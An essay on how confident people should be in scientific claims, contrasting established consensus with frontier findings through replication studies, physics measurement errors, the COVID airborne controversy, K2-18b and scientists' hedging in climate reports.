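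The 95% figure is also hard to apply to past theories. New surveys can measure agreement about present claims, but nobody surveyed chemists about phlogiston. Historians can find out whether scientists were still arguing about a theory, but not whether 93% or 96% of them agreed. Vickers suggests looking for open debate in journals and at conferences, which should be easy to find if agreement is below 95%. This is a reasonable rough guide, although scientists don't always publish their doubts.

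Alai accepts the record but asks why the criterion works. Scientists might agree because they follow one another, and Vickers grants that the pressure to conform may be stronger now than in the past. Alai says Vickers ultimately relies on the criterion having worked so far. If conformity can also produce 95% agreement, past success is a weak reason to expect the criterion to keep working.

Alai offers a better reason, which is that scientists may agree on a theory because it has made risky predictions that came true. In the 1840s John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier used Newton's theory to predict where an unknown planet would be, and astronomers found Neptune within about one degree of the predicted position. A random guess would come that close only about once in 180 tries. That is the chance of success if the theory had nothing to do with the truth. Alai takes it as the chance that their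 hypotheses were false, which isn't quite right. The successful prediction gives a likelihood ratio of up to 180 in the theory's favor, and how probable the theory then becomes depends on how probable it was before.

Newton's theory also illustrates Alai's last objection, because it made this prediction but is false as a universal law. He compares such theories to "All swans are white", which is false because some Australian swans are black, but correctly predicts the colour of every wild swan in Europe. Alai therefore thinks that 95% agreement shows at most that a claim is partly true, and that scientists may later keep only part of it.

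Vickers counts benzene's six-sided ring among the successes of consensus, but his earlier list of false theories that made successful predictions, reprinted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, includes August Kekulé's theory of the benzene molecule. Kekulé was right about the ring but wrong about the bonds that hold it together, so a chemist could have been nearly certain of the molecule's shape and been right, but not of every detail of the theory.

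A false claim can also last, because scientists might never find an error that made no difference to anything they could observe. This matters for theories about what the world is ultimately made of, but hardly for the claim that smoking causes cancer, since it is hard to imagine how that claim could be wrong and all the evidence still be as it is.

### What a perfect record can prove

Suppose that Vickers is right that no claim meeting his conditions has ever fallen. How much confidence this justifies depends on how many such claims there have been. If each has the same chance r of failing, and they fail independently, the chance of seeing no failures among n claims is

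(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e⁻ʳⁿ

If the failure rate is r, the chance of seeing no failures in n cases drops to 5% when rn is about 3. If r were larger than 3/n, there would be at least a 95% chance of seeing one or more failures. Statisticians therefore use 3/n as an upper limit on the failure rate when they have seen no failures.

| Independent claims, none overturned | Upper limit on the failure rate | Confidence the record supports |
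|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | 90% |
| 300 | 1% | 99% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 99.9% |

According to Alai, Vickers lists 30 claims or bodies of knowledge that met the criterion long ago. These are examples rather than a full count, but 30 cases alone can't rule out a failure rate of nearly one in ten. Supporting 99.9% confidence from the record alone would require 3,000 cases.

Geologists have dated thousands of rocks, but those dates depend on the same few rates of radioactive decay, so one mistake about the rates could make many of the dates wrong. If 3,000 claims fall into 30 groups of 100, and the claims in each group are either all right or all wrong, they count as only 30 independent cases and the limit goes back up to about 10%. Claims that scientists accepted recently should also count for less, because they have had little time to fail.

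The limit also assumes that nobody adjusted the criterion to fit the record. Vickers already knew which theories had been overturned when he chose his conditions. If historians had found an overturned claim with 96% support, he could have set the threshold at 97%. A better test would be to list the claims that meet the conditions now and check whether any are overturned over the next century.

However, the criterion could still be reliable despite a counterexample. If one of 300 independent claims had been overturned, Vickers could no longer say "never", but the upper limit on the failure rate would rise only from 1% to about 1.6%. A critic would need to find several counterexamples to show that claims of this kind are unreliable.

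The true failure rate of established conclusions could be far below the upper limit. We would expect a record of 300 successes if the rate were one in a million, but the record is too short to show that the rate is that low. Justifying more than about 99% confidence therefore requires evidence for the particular claim. Biologists can be far more than 99% sure of common descent because the evidence for it is so varied, whatever the record of other claims.

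## Why high confidence misleads in frontier research

Unlike common descent, a frontier claim usually rests on only one or a few experiments. The best evidence for scientific caution comes from frontier research, where researchers who check recent results keep finding that the reported certainty was too high, in physics as well as in psychology and medicine.

### Error bars in physics

Physicists report a measurement with an error bar, a range within which they expect the true value to lie. Calibrated 98% ranges contain the true value 98% of the time. *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff 2012, first published in 1986) compared old measurements with the better values that physicists obtained later. For 306 estimates of the properties of particles, the later value fell outside the 98% range 7% of the time instead of 2%. In seven smaller sets of 14 to 40 estimates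 each, the share that fell outside ranged from 7% to 57%, with a median of 14%.

Physicists also agree on "recommended values", whose error bars are supposed to allow for every source of error. *Cognitive Challenges in Estimating Uncertainty* (2008), a draft from the US Climate Change Science Program, reports that the error bar on the recommended speed of light excluded today's value for about 25 years in the early twentieth century. These bars were one standard deviation wide, so they should exclude the true value about a third of the time, and a single miss would mean little. But measurements from 1935 to 1941 converged on a figure 17 km per second too low, which suggests that the physicists made the same mistake or were reassured by each other's results.

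An error of 17 km per second is about 0.006% of the speed of light. A physicist in 1940 could have been practically certain, and correct, that light travels at about 300,000 km per second. She would have been overconfident only about the last few digits.

Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, made a much larger comparison, using 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. He didn't need to know the true values, because he compared measurements of the same quantity with each other. If two laboratories report x₁ and x₂ with uncertainties u₁ and u₂, their disagreement is

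z = |x₁ − x₂| / √(u₁² + u₂²)

For example, results of 100 ± 3 and 110 ± 4 differ by 10 and have a combined uncertainty of 5, so z is 2. If the errors follow a bell curve and the scientists have estimated their size correctly, z should hardly ever exceed 5.

| Kind of measurement | Pairs with z above 2 | Pairs with z above 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected from a bell curve | 4.6% | 0.00006% |
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% |
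| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% |
| Medicine | 18% | 2.0% |
| Physical constants | 22% | 7.8% |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 12% |

Disagreements above 5 standard deviations were more than 100,000 times as common for physical constants as a bell curve would predict. Much of this may come from G, the constant in Newton's law of gravity, which is very hard to measure. Extreme disagreements were less common when Bailey left G out. So physicists can be nearly certain how gravity weakens with distance in the laboratory and still disagree about exactly how strong it is.

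In the comparisons in the table's bottom row, laboratories measured the same sample without knowing what answer to expect or what the others had found. Their results disagreed more often than those of particle physicists, who usually know the earlier measurements. Bailey also found that physics measurements agreed better when they were published close together in time. Some of the agreement in physics probably comes from shared expectations or methods, so the true errors may be larger than the table suggests.

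### Repeating experiments

Outside physics, many papers report that an effect exists, and other researchers can check this by repeating the study with new data. *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals, using the original materials where possible. Of the original results, 97 were statistically significant, which usually means that results at least as strong would occur less than 5% of the time if there were no effect. Only 35 of those 97 were significant in the repeats. About 89 would have been expected if all the effects were real and as large as first reported. On average, the effects were half as large as in the original studies.

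A much larger project called SCORE published its results in April 2026. Tyner and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, tested 274 claims from 164 papers in fields from economics to education. Most of the new studies were large enough that they would almost certainly detect an effect of the original size. 49% of the papers replicated by the usual standard, a significant result in the same direction as the original. Another 10% gave a significant result in the opposite direction. The typical correlation was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the new ones.

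Biomedical results have replicated no better. The Scientist reports that a Brazilian project analysed 97 repeats of 47 experiments and put the replication rate between 15% and 45%. The team had first discarded almost a third of the repeats because laboratories had departed from the agreed procedure, so fair repeats are also hard to carry out.

We can't conclude that half of these findings are false. Tyner and colleagues judged replication success in 13 ways and got rates from 29% to 75%. López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, argues that one original study and one repeat often don't contain enough information to show whether a finding is true. When he combined each pair using methods that correct for bias in the original, he could reject "no effect" in 59% to 81% of cases. But the combined estimates were much closer to the small effects in the repeats than to the large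 ones in the originals. Many of the original studies may therefore have detected a real effect but overestimated its size.

The samples weren't random either, since teams chose studies they had the skills and money to repeat. A replication rate is also evidence of how much confidence new findings deserve, not of how much their authors had. Still, anyone who gave each of these claims a 95% credence was clearly overconfident.

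Some results change even when nobody collects new data. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), SCORE researchers could get the data for only 24% of 600 papers. They repeated the original analysis for 143 papers and got exactly the same results for 54%. In another part of the project, at least five independent analysts reanalysed the data from each of 100 papers however they thought best. They reached the original conclusion 74% of the time, but got nearly the same number only 34% of the time.

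Even in newer work, a reader who assumes that published numbers are exactly right will often be wrong. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) describes checks of 64 articles that one leading journal published in 2024 and 2025. The checkers could fully reproduce 58% of the articles from the authors' final dataset, but only 28% from the raw data. *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, 2026) describes using a language model to check the data and code behind 4,452 economics articles. The model flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of them, though some were in appendices, and a discrepancy needn't affect an article's conclusion.

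### Why new findings fail

High confidence in a new claim can mislead partly because the claim has passed few tests. Suppose that only one in ten of the ideas in some field is true, so the starting odds are 1 to 9. A typical study might detect a true effect 80% of the time and give a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no effect, so a positive result multiplies the odds by 16. After the first success, which would get most of the attention, the odds are 16 to 9, or a probability of 64%. A second independent success raises this to about 97%, and a third to 99.8%.

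Researchers can also choose how to analyse their data. If they try several analyses and report only one that succeeds, the rate of false alarms might rise from 5% to 20%. The likelihood ratio then falls to 4, and after one success the claim has only a 31% chance of being true.

Journals add another filter by preferring positive results. Tyner and colleagues found that about 90% of the claims in a sample of 200 papers were statistically significant. This filter makes published effects look too large even when they are real. In a study of 100 people, a correlation must be at least about 0.20 to reach significance. If the true correlation is 0.10, every significant result in the right direction will be at least about twice the true value. Honest researchers could still have published an exaggerated figure, because the studies that happened to get smaller figures went unpublished.

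Errors that nobody has thought of are harder to correct. Bailey says that during the LEP collider's first five years, physicists didn't realise that local trains were affecting their measurements of the Z boson's mass. Current leaking from an electric railway ran through the collider's vacuum pipe and disturbed its magnetic field. Collecting more data alone could not have removed this error. Laboratories also make plain mistakes. In a comparison of radioactivity in water, one laboratory reported 139,352 becquerels per kilogram with an uncertainty of less than one, a result so far from the others that Bailey thinks it was an obvious mistake.

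Particle physicists have learned from past failures to demand a "five-sigma" result before they announce a discovery. Under a bell curve, a fluctuation that large in either direction would happen about six times in ten million. But the rule only protects against chance fluctuations, not errors in the experiment. In 2011 physicists reported six-sigma evidence that particles called neutrinos had travelled faster than light, but the result came from faulty equipment, including a badly connected cable.

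### Exaggeration on the way to the public

Most people hear about new research from the news, and by then the claims have often become stronger. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases from leading British universities with the papers they described, looking for three kinds of exaggeration: firmer advice than the paper gave, a claim of cause where the paper had found only a correlation, and conclusions about humans from work on animals or cells. Each kind appeared in between 33% and 40% of the relevant press releases.

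When a press release exaggerated a causal claim, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when it didn't. For conclusions about humans, the figures were 86% and 10%. This is only a correlation, and some stories might have exaggerated anyway, but it suggests that journalists get much of their overconfidence from universities. Universities may gain little from exaggerating, because exaggerated releases weren't significantly more likely to get into the news.

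Sumner and colleagues used the journal article as their baseline, so they couldn't count exaggeration already in the article. The economist Charles Manski addresses this earlier stage in *The Lure of Incredible Certitude* (2018). He uses "incredible certitude" for exact predictions and estimates that rest on stronger assumptions than researchers can defend. His main example is the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates what proposed laws will cost the US government. In 2017 it predicted that a health bill would reduce deficits by $337 billion over ten years. The office said this was uncertain but gave no range. Another economist had written that some forecasts of this kind could honestly be doubled or halved. With that much uncertainty, the saving could have been anything from about $170 billion to $670 billion.

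Manski thinks researchers overstate their certainty partly because of incentives. Other scientists reward strong and novel findings, and clients and politicians want a single number. He accepts the argument that a single number simplifies decisions and helps people coordinate, but only in limited cases. He suggests that the budget office publish a low and a high figure instead of a single one. Researchers can be precise about uncertainty, and he praises climate scientists for the effort they put into measuring theirs.

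### Whether COVID-19 was airborne

On 28 March 2020, only about three months after the disease became known, the World Health Organization (WHO) posted on Twitter, "FACT: #COVID19 is NOT airborne". It said the virus spread mainly in droplets from coughs, sneezes and speech, which were too heavy to hang in the air.

There was already evidence against this. On 10 March a choir in Washington State had rehearsed indoors for two and a half hours with one infected singer. Of the other 60 people there, 52 became confirmed or probable cases, which is hard to explain by droplets that fall within a metre or two. In July, 239 scientists signed a letter asking health authorities to recognise airborne spread. That month the WHO accepted that this might happen in crowded indoor spaces, but it did not plainly call the virus airborne on its website until December 2021.

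The WHO's statement was at least an understandable guess in the technical sense of "airborne". Hospital specialists had taught for decades that most respiratory infections spread by droplets, and they used "airborne" only for a few diseases such as measles. But most people would have taken the statement to mean that the virus didn't travel through the air, and might have seen less reason to open a window.

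The general rule about droplets was old, but it had hardly been tested on this virus. Manski calls carrying a conclusion over to a new case without good grounds "wishful extrapolation". The rule itself was also less secure than the doctors who taught it believed, because researchers who study airborne particles had doubts about it. The WHO could have said that the virus seemed to spread mostly at close range, and that nobody yet knew how often it spread through the air.

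### A possible sign of life on K2-18b

In April 2025 a team led by Nikku Madhusudhan at Cambridge reported a possible sign of life on K2-18b, a planet 124 light years away. When the planet passes in front of its star, gases in its atmosphere absorb particular colours of starlight. Using the James Webb Space Telescope, the team found an absorption pattern that fitted dimethyl sulfide, a similar gas, or both. On Earth these gases come mainly from living things, especially plankton.

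The result was at the three-sigma level, which the university's press release explained as a 0.3% probability that it had occurred by chance. Many readers would take that as 99.7% confidence in the gas, or even in life. But the 0.3% is roughly how often random noise would produce such a pattern if neither gas were there. It doesn't allow for faults in the data processing, or for other gases that could produce the same pattern. (In Bailey's particle physics data, differences of more than three sigma were about 28 times as common as they should have been.)

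Other astronomers soon reanalysed the data. Jake Taylor at Oxford found that a flat line, with no sign of any gas, fitted about as well. Rafael Luque and colleagues in Chicago combined these observations with earlier ones and found too little evidence for either gas. Luis Welbanks and colleagues showed that many other gases could explain the pattern. Further observations that year confirmed methane and carbon dioxide but did not firmly detect dimethyl sulfide. Chemists had also found dimethyl sulfide on a comet, which suggests that it can form without life.

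Madhusudhan's team said it needed more observations, and it didn't say it had found life. Its claim could still turn out to be true. But within weeks, other astronomers showed that the evidence depended heavily on how one analysed the data, and it was never sensible to be 99.7% confident in the claim.

### Long-open questions in mathematics

The line between established and frontier claims is unusually clear in mathematics, because a proof can settle a question. Until a proof exists, mathematicians have only their expectations. Several long-open questions were answered in the autumn of 2026, so we can compare what experts expected with what turned out to be true.

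One concerned the permanent of a matrix, whose formula is that of the more familiar determinant without the minus signs. Computers can calculate determinants quickly, but since the late 1970s most experts had expected that no method could calculate permanents with only a modest number of additions and multiplications, a conjecture known as VP ≠ VNP. In November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that the experts were right, with versions that a computer can check. Scott Aaronson described the proofs on his blog that month.

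Experts have twice been wrong about how quickly large numbers can be multiplied. The method that children learn takes about n² steps for two n-digit numbers. In 1960 Andrey Kolmogorov conjectured that nobody could do much better, and a student, Anatoly Karatsuba, found a faster method within about a week. In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen conjectured that the limit was about n log n steps, a speed that David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven reached in 2019. OpenAI later published an AI-generated method that takes very slightly fewer steps, and Harvey noted in October 2026 that people had widely believed n log n to be the best possible.

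The other disproved conjecture was about polyhedra, shapes with flat faces, in many dimensions. In 1957 Warren Hirsch suggested that you can always get from one corner to any other along a small number of edges, and gave an exact limit. Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010. Many mathematicians then hoped to prove a weaker version, the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which allows more edges but still requires their number to grow fairly slowly with the size of the problem. As Gil Kalai reported in November 2026, OpenAI's AI disproved that as well. Mathematicians had probably never believed the weaker version as firmly as they believed VP ≠ VNP, especially after the original had failed.

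Three questions are too few to show how often mathematicians guess correctly, and surprising answers attract more attention. But these results do show that even an expectation everyone has shared for fifty years is much weaker evidence than a proof. Harvey and van der Hoeven's theorem remains true, and only the unproved belief that nobody could beat their method turned out to be false.

### One level of confidence for both kinds of claim

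The many failures in frontier research are not a good reason to become less sure of everything. Suppose 100 established claims are all true, and 50 of 100 frontier claims are true. Someone who gives all 200 a credence of 75% is perfectly calibrated overall, because 150 of them are true, but is underconfident in the established claims and overconfident in the frontier ones.

| | Stated confidence | Share true | Error |
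|---|---|---|---|
| 100 established claims | 75% | 100% | 25 points underconfident |
| 100 frontier claims | 75% | 50% | 25 points overconfident |
| All 200 together | 75% | 75% | none |

Being calibrated on average is not enough, because her figure is still wrong for every claim she might be asked about. This is an extreme form of the hard-easy effect. Her total penalty under the logarithmic score is about 112. It would be about 69 if she gave the established claims 99.9% and the frontier claims 50%.

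The example also shows why evidence about one group can mislead people about the other. If she learns that half of new psychology findings fail to replicate, she should be less confident in such findings, but becoming less confident that DNA carries hereditary information in cells would make her less accurate. People make the opposite mistake when they cite the success of established science to defend a finding from last month's headlines.

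### How confident statements compound

A conclusion at the frontier often depends on several uncertain claims at once. If ten independent statements each have a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

In an interview with the environmental economics magazine Resources, the risk analyst Roger Cooke calls it a "confidence trap" to mistake high confidence in each of several statements for high confidence that all of them are true. In his example, a person can be fairly confident that one throw of a die won't be a six, and equally confident about each of the next three, but the chance of no six in four throws is only about 48%. People fall into the trap because "I have high confidence in all of these" could refer to each statement or to the whole set.

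The 35% figure assumes that the ten statements are independent. If they all relied on one assumption and would be true or false together, the chance that all were true would be 90%. If errors tended to occur in different statements, the chance could be far lower than 35%. Estimating the reliability of a chain of reasoning therefore requires considering what its steps have in common.

The case for life on K2-18b depended on at least three steps. The pattern in the light had to be real, dimethyl sulfide or its relative had to be the cause, and living things had to be the source of the gas. Even if each step had an 80% chance of being right given the earlier ones, which was generous for all three, the chance of life would be only about 51%.

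Errors in the individual probabilities make this worse. Cooke and a colleague reviewed studies in which 320 experts had given ranges for quantities in their own field that researchers could check. Nearly three quarters of the experts failed a statistical test of calibration at the usual 5% level. If the ten statements at 90% really deserve 80%, the chance that all are true falls from 35% to 11%.

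Uncertainty accumulates much more slowly across established claims than across new findings. If ten independent claims each have a 99.9% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is about 99%. Engineers can therefore build long arguments from established physics, while a theory that depends on ten promising new findings is probably wrong somewhere.

### How to tell which kind a claim is

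People can often predict whether a finding will replicate. In two parts of the SCORE project, groups of people did so with 76% and 78% accuracy by the best measures. The project's three automated systems weren't consistently good at this. The Center for Open Science adds that different measures of a finding's credibility were only weakly related, so it's risky to rely on just one.

The most useful sign that a finding is reliable is probably agreement between different methods, which is worth much more than a large number of similar reports. *Scientific progress despite irreproducibility* (Shiffrin, Börner and Stigler, 2017) describes a nineteenth-century belief that the noise of battle causes rain. A survey of American Civil War officers seemed to confirm this repeatedly, but it asked them only to recall battles that were soon followed by rain. Congress eventually paid for a test in Texas,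 where firing cannons failed to produce rain. More reports from officers would not have helped, because they would have shared the same flaw.

Another sign of whether a finding will replicate is the strength of the original result, which predicted replication success in the Open Science Collaboration's project better than the experience of either research team did. A result that only just reaches statistical significance deserves suspicion, particularly if it is surprising and the researchers could have analysed the data in many ways. A result is more credible if other people reach the same answer from the same data, though this can't reveal a fault in the data.

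Better measurements also help distinguish real effects from false ones, because a real effect should become clearer while a false one tends to shrink towards zero. In particle and nuclear physics, uncertainties typically halve about every 15 years, so Bailey thinks physicists can often wait for a better measurement. In medicine, new studies are usually less precise than the best earlier one, because halving the uncertainty can mean recruiting four times as many patients. A medical claim can therefore stay at the frontier for much longer.

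Disagreement among specialists is a warning even when the official body is confident, as it was about airborne spread. Vickers's criterion also relies on this warning sign. When a claim is a number, one should also check how many digits the evidence supports.

None of these signs applies to a whole field. The Open Science Collaboration found replication rates ranging from 23% for social psychology in one journal to 53% for cognitive psychology in another. Bailey found that large disagreements were much rarer when national laboratories compared standards of length and mass than when they measured things like mercury in salmon. Astronomers are sure that K2-18b exists and has methane in its atmosphere, but they don't know whether the atmosphere also contains dimethyl sulfide.

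Shiffrin and colleagues explain that fields contain such a mixture because scientists have to try many ideas to find a few good ones. Scientists can make rapid progress even if most reports are wrong or unimportant, because they ignore most of the failures and build on what works. Shiffrin and colleagues estimate that if only 10% of the roughly 6,000 presentations at one annual neuroscience meeting were valid and important, the meeting would still produce more than one such result for each day of the year. Findings that other researchers keep using get tested many more times, and some become established.

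A failure in frontier research may also have little to do with the underlying theory. In the 1820s Laplace expected the atmosphere to have tides, as the sea does, and looked for them in decades of air pressure readings from Paris. The tides were real, but he found nothing because Paris was a very bad place to look for them. His failure was no reason to doubt that the Moon's gravity pulls on the Earth.

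## Whether scientists state less confidence than they hold

A scientist who judges the evidence correctly may still express less confidence than she has. It is hard to find out how often this happens because nobody can directly observe how confident a scientist is. Researchers have tried rewording survey questions, asking scientists what they privately thought, and comparing old predictions with later events.

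### A survey about the cause of COVID-19

By 2023 hardly any scientist seriously doubted that a virus causes COVID-19. Vickers, Adamo and colleagues (2024) surveyed scientists about it in *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion*, mainly to test a quick survey method. They emailed 20,085 scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries to ask whether science had put the viral cause "beyond reasonable doubt". About a third (6,807) replied, and 93.2% of them agreed or strongly agreed. Lack of expertise doesn't explain the remaining 6.8%, since 93.5% of the physicists agreed.

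On this measure, one of the safest claims in medicine falls short of the 95% agreement that Vickers himself uses to identify claims that will last. Vickers and colleagues suggest treating 93% as a baseline, so a similarly worded survey about climate change wouldn't need a higher figure to show a solid consensus.

They also list reasons other than real disagreement why a scientist might not have agreed. Some scientists think nothing in science is beyond reasonable doubt, perhaps influenced by the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientists can refute theories but never prove them. Others may have found the statement too simple. One participant said the virus triggered the disease but lifestyle and other illnesses helped cause it. Some people enjoy challenging accepted ideas, and some choose "neutral" to avoid giving an opinion. A few probably answered carelessly or as a joke, or picked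 "strongly disagree" because it came first. Local problems at a few institutions may have lowered the average further.

One of those institutions was CONICET, Argentina's leading public research body, where only 78% agreed. Vickers and his colleagues surveyed its scientists again in December 2023 with a new statement in Spanish, which said that scientific evidence shows us that a virus causes COVID-19. Of the 143 scientists who replied, 127 strongly agreed, 15 agreed and one was neutral, so agreement was above 99%.

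Vickers and colleagues offer two explanations for the earlier result. Many scientists who train in Argentina take courses in the philosophy of science, and the colleague who emailed them had introduced herself as a philosopher. The scientists may have thought she was testing their philosophical care rather than asking about the virus. The phrase "beyond reasonable doubt" may also have seemed awkward, and some may have interpreted it word by word.

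The language and the phrase changed at the same time, so this wasn't a clean experiment. The second survey also came six months later, got fewer replies and didn't include a reminder. The missing reminder matters because people who reply late tend to agree less. In the original survey, agreement was 95.2% among the first 4,505 people to reply and, by subtraction, about 89% among the rest. The votes were anonymous, so nobody knows whether the doubters at CONICET changed their answers or ignored the second email. A better test would give each version, in the same language, to a random half of the scientists.

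Still, chance can't explain a rise from 78% to 99%, and Argentine scientists are unlikely to have had serious doubts about the virus in June and lost them by December. Most of those who didn't agree the first time were probably objecting to the phrase "beyond reasonable doubt". If they objected because science is never certain, they were mistaken, since the phrase doesn't mean beyond all doubt. "Shows" is arguably stronger, because evidence can't show something that is false.

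### Professional reasons for hedging

Scientists also hedge when they report their results. In *What is useful research?*, an editorial in *Environmental Health*, Ozonoff and Grandjean (2020) joke that the hedge is "the official flower of epidemiology". They think researchers soften their conclusions to protect themselves, because seeming balanced, modest and even sceptical of their own findings gives critics less to attack. Researchers may also weaken a conclusion so that colleagues will agree to it. Ozonoff and Grandjean are drawing on their experience as editors and didn't measure how common hedging is.

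Many hedges are accurate. A researcher with one small study should write "may", since many new findings fail to replicate. The question is whether she would still hedge if she were nearly sure.

A simple model suggests when self-protection would lead her to do so. Suppose that stating something plainly and being wrong would damage her reputation 50 times as much as needlessly hedging something true. If her credence is p, a plain statement has an expected cost of 50(1 − p), and a hedge has an expected cost of p. She does better to speak plainly only if

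p > 50/51 ≈ 98%

At 95% confidence she will therefore hedge, and her readers may think she is much less sure than she is. But at 99.99%, her expected penalty is only 0.005 for the plain statement and almost 1 for the hedge. Fear of being wrong can explain why scientists hedge about promising new results, but it doesn't explain well why they hedge about common descent. Habit, or the belief that good scientists never sound certain, explains that better.

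The penalties may also depend on the direction of the mistake. A climate scientist may face more ridicule for predicting a disaster that doesn't happen than for failing to predict one that does.

### Erring on the side of least drama

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argue in *Climate change prediction* (2013) that this has biased climate science towards mild predictions, a tendency they call "erring on the side of least drama". Their main evidence comes from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for the world's governments.

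In 2001 the IPCC projected that sea level would rise by less than 2 mm a year, but between 1993 and 2006 it rose by 3.3 mm a year. Arctic summer sea ice also shrank faster than the models had predicted. The IPCC's projections left out the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost could release, although permafrost holds more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere.

The IPCC prepared its 2007 report amid new evidence that parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet were changing much faster than models had predicted. The report projected a sea level rise of 18 to 59 cm by 2100, and stated that these figures left out any future acceleration in ice flow, because its authors didn't trust the models to predict it. Soon afterwards, individual scientists published estimates of up to two metres. Several of the report's authors told interviewers that they had made the best judgement they could with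 the information they had.

Brysse and colleagues also describe what can happen to scientists who give a dramatic warning. In February 1992 NASA warned that a large hole in the ozone layer might open over the Arctic that spring. The chemistry was sound, but the late winter was warmer than expected and no hole appeared. Newspapers accused NASA of crying wolf, and a spokesman said it would issue no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell". (In 2011 an Arctic ozone hole did form, comparable to those in some Antarctic years.)

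Brysse and colleagues argue that scientists resist dramatic ideas even when nobody outside science cares, so public attacks can't be the whole explanation. In the 1980s many geologists were reluctant to accept that a meteorite had wiped out the dinosaurs, partly because geologists had long preferred gradual causes to sudden catastrophes. Brysse and colleagues think scientists value restraint and lack of emotion, so an alarming result feels unscientific to them and they demand more evidence for it. Standard statistical tests also guard more strictly against false alarms than against missed effects.

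The dinosaur case is less convincing than the others. Scientists should want strong evidence before they accept a rare and unfamiliar cause, and most geologists did accept the meteorite explanation as the evidence improved. Their caution would be a bias only if they had demanded more evidence than the idea's initial improbability justified.

Two interviews come closest to showing a gap between held and stated confidence. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, said that scientists' best guesses for many climate scenarios "were actually worse than those in the report". Neil Harris, an ozone chemist who had contributed to two IPCC reports, thought that every report had underemphasized the extreme possibilities. He suggested that authors had become more cautious after industry attacked Ben Santer, who led the chapter in the 1995 report that attributed warming to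 human activity. These are two people's impressions, and we can't check them because nobody recorded the authors' private estimates at the time.

### Low estimates and low confidence

Most of the other evidence for least drama is about how large an effect scientists predicted, which is a separate matter from how sure they said they were. Suppose an oceanographer privately expects the sea to rise by 60 cm, and is 90% sure that the figure will be between 30 cm and 120 cm. There are at least two ways she could understate this:

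- She could say that the sea "might possibly" rise by between 30 cm and 120 cm. This understates her confidence but not the amount.
- She could say that she is 90% sure of a rise of between 30 cm and 50 cm. This understates the amount, and it also claims more precision than she believes she has.

The second statement sounds cautious but is overconfident. A reader of the IPCC's 2007 range who missed the warning about ice could likewise have been too sure that the sea would rise by less than 60 cm. Scientists who underestimate how bad something will be may have been too confident in a mild outcome, so the underestimate is not evidence that they were underconfident.

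A low prediction also doesn't show that scientists privately expected something worse, because they may have reported exactly what they believed and been wrong. Only the interviews provide evidence of what they privately expected, and that evidence is indirect.

The evidence that scientists' predictions are too low is mixed. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020) compared 17 projections of global temperature made between 1970 and 2001 with the temperatures observed afterwards, up to 2017. Ten were consistent with the observed warming, four projected too much, and three projected too little.

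Some of these errors came from wrong guesses about future emissions, which climate models can't predict. Hausfather and colleagues therefore also compared how much warming each model produced for a given change in greenhouse gases and other human influences. On this measure, 14 of the 17 were consistent with observations, two were too sensitive and one wasn't sensitive enough. The best-known projection, the middle scenario that James Hansen's team published in 1988, overestimated the warming by about 54%, mostly because it assumed too much growth in methane and some other gases.

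"Consistent" is a fairly lenient standard, because temperatures vary naturally and the uncertainty over a short period is large. But no more than half of the misses were too low, which suggests that modellers were not systematically playing down the warming.

Science Feedback's *New York Times op-ed claiming scientists underestimated climate change lacks supporting evidence* collects climate scientists' reviews of the op-ed "How Scientists Got Climate Change So Wrong". The reviewers said that overall warming had gone roughly as projected, and that the IPCC's first report, in 1990, had if anything projected slightly too much. They agreed that polar ice had melted faster than scientists had predicted early on, but one reviewer, Alexis Berg, attributed this to how little anyone knew about the ice at the time.

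Least drama may therefore be a problem for ice and sea level without being a general bias in climate science. Even the sea level record is mixed. Brysse and colleagues cite an analysis by Roger Pielke Jr. in which sea level rose faster than two of the first three IPCC reports had forecast, but more slowly than the middle forecast in the 1990 report.

### Seepage and the warming "pause"

Scientists might also understate their findings by picking up the language of people who reject them. Lewandowsky, Oreskes and colleagues argue in *Seepage* (2015) that this has happened in climate science. In his summary of the paper on Shaping Tomorrow's World, Lewandowsky gives two signs of it: scientists adopt assumptions or language from outside science or from a small group of dissenters, and these depart from the scientists' own earlier standards without good reason.

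Lewandowsky suggests three psychological causes. Scientists whom critics call alarmists may play down risks to avoid fitting the stereotype. If a minority gets a lot of attention, members of the majority may wrongly think few people agree with them and keep quiet. And people tend to think propaganda affects others more than themselves, so scientists may not notice its effect on them. Psychologists have studied all three effects in other settings, but those studies don't show that the effects changed what climate scientists wrote.

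The main example is the so-called pause in global warming. The year 1998 was exceptionally hot, and surface temperatures rose more slowly over the next 15 years or so. People who disputed climate science said that warming had stopped. Scientists then wrote many papers about the "pause" or "hiatus", and Lewandowsky and his colleagues examined more than 40 of them, according to Inside Climate News' *Climate Denial Takes a Toll on Scientists—and Science*. Three of these researchers complained in *Hiatus or Bye-atus?* (Lewandowsky, Risbey and Oreskes, 2015) that the IPCC's latest report had treated the hiatus as an accepted fact.

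Over the 15 years up to 2007, temperatures rose unusually fast and departed further from the long-term trend than they did during the "pause". But scientists did not write a comparable set of papers asking whether warming had become catastrophic. Lewandowsky and his colleagues think pressure from one side explains the difference.

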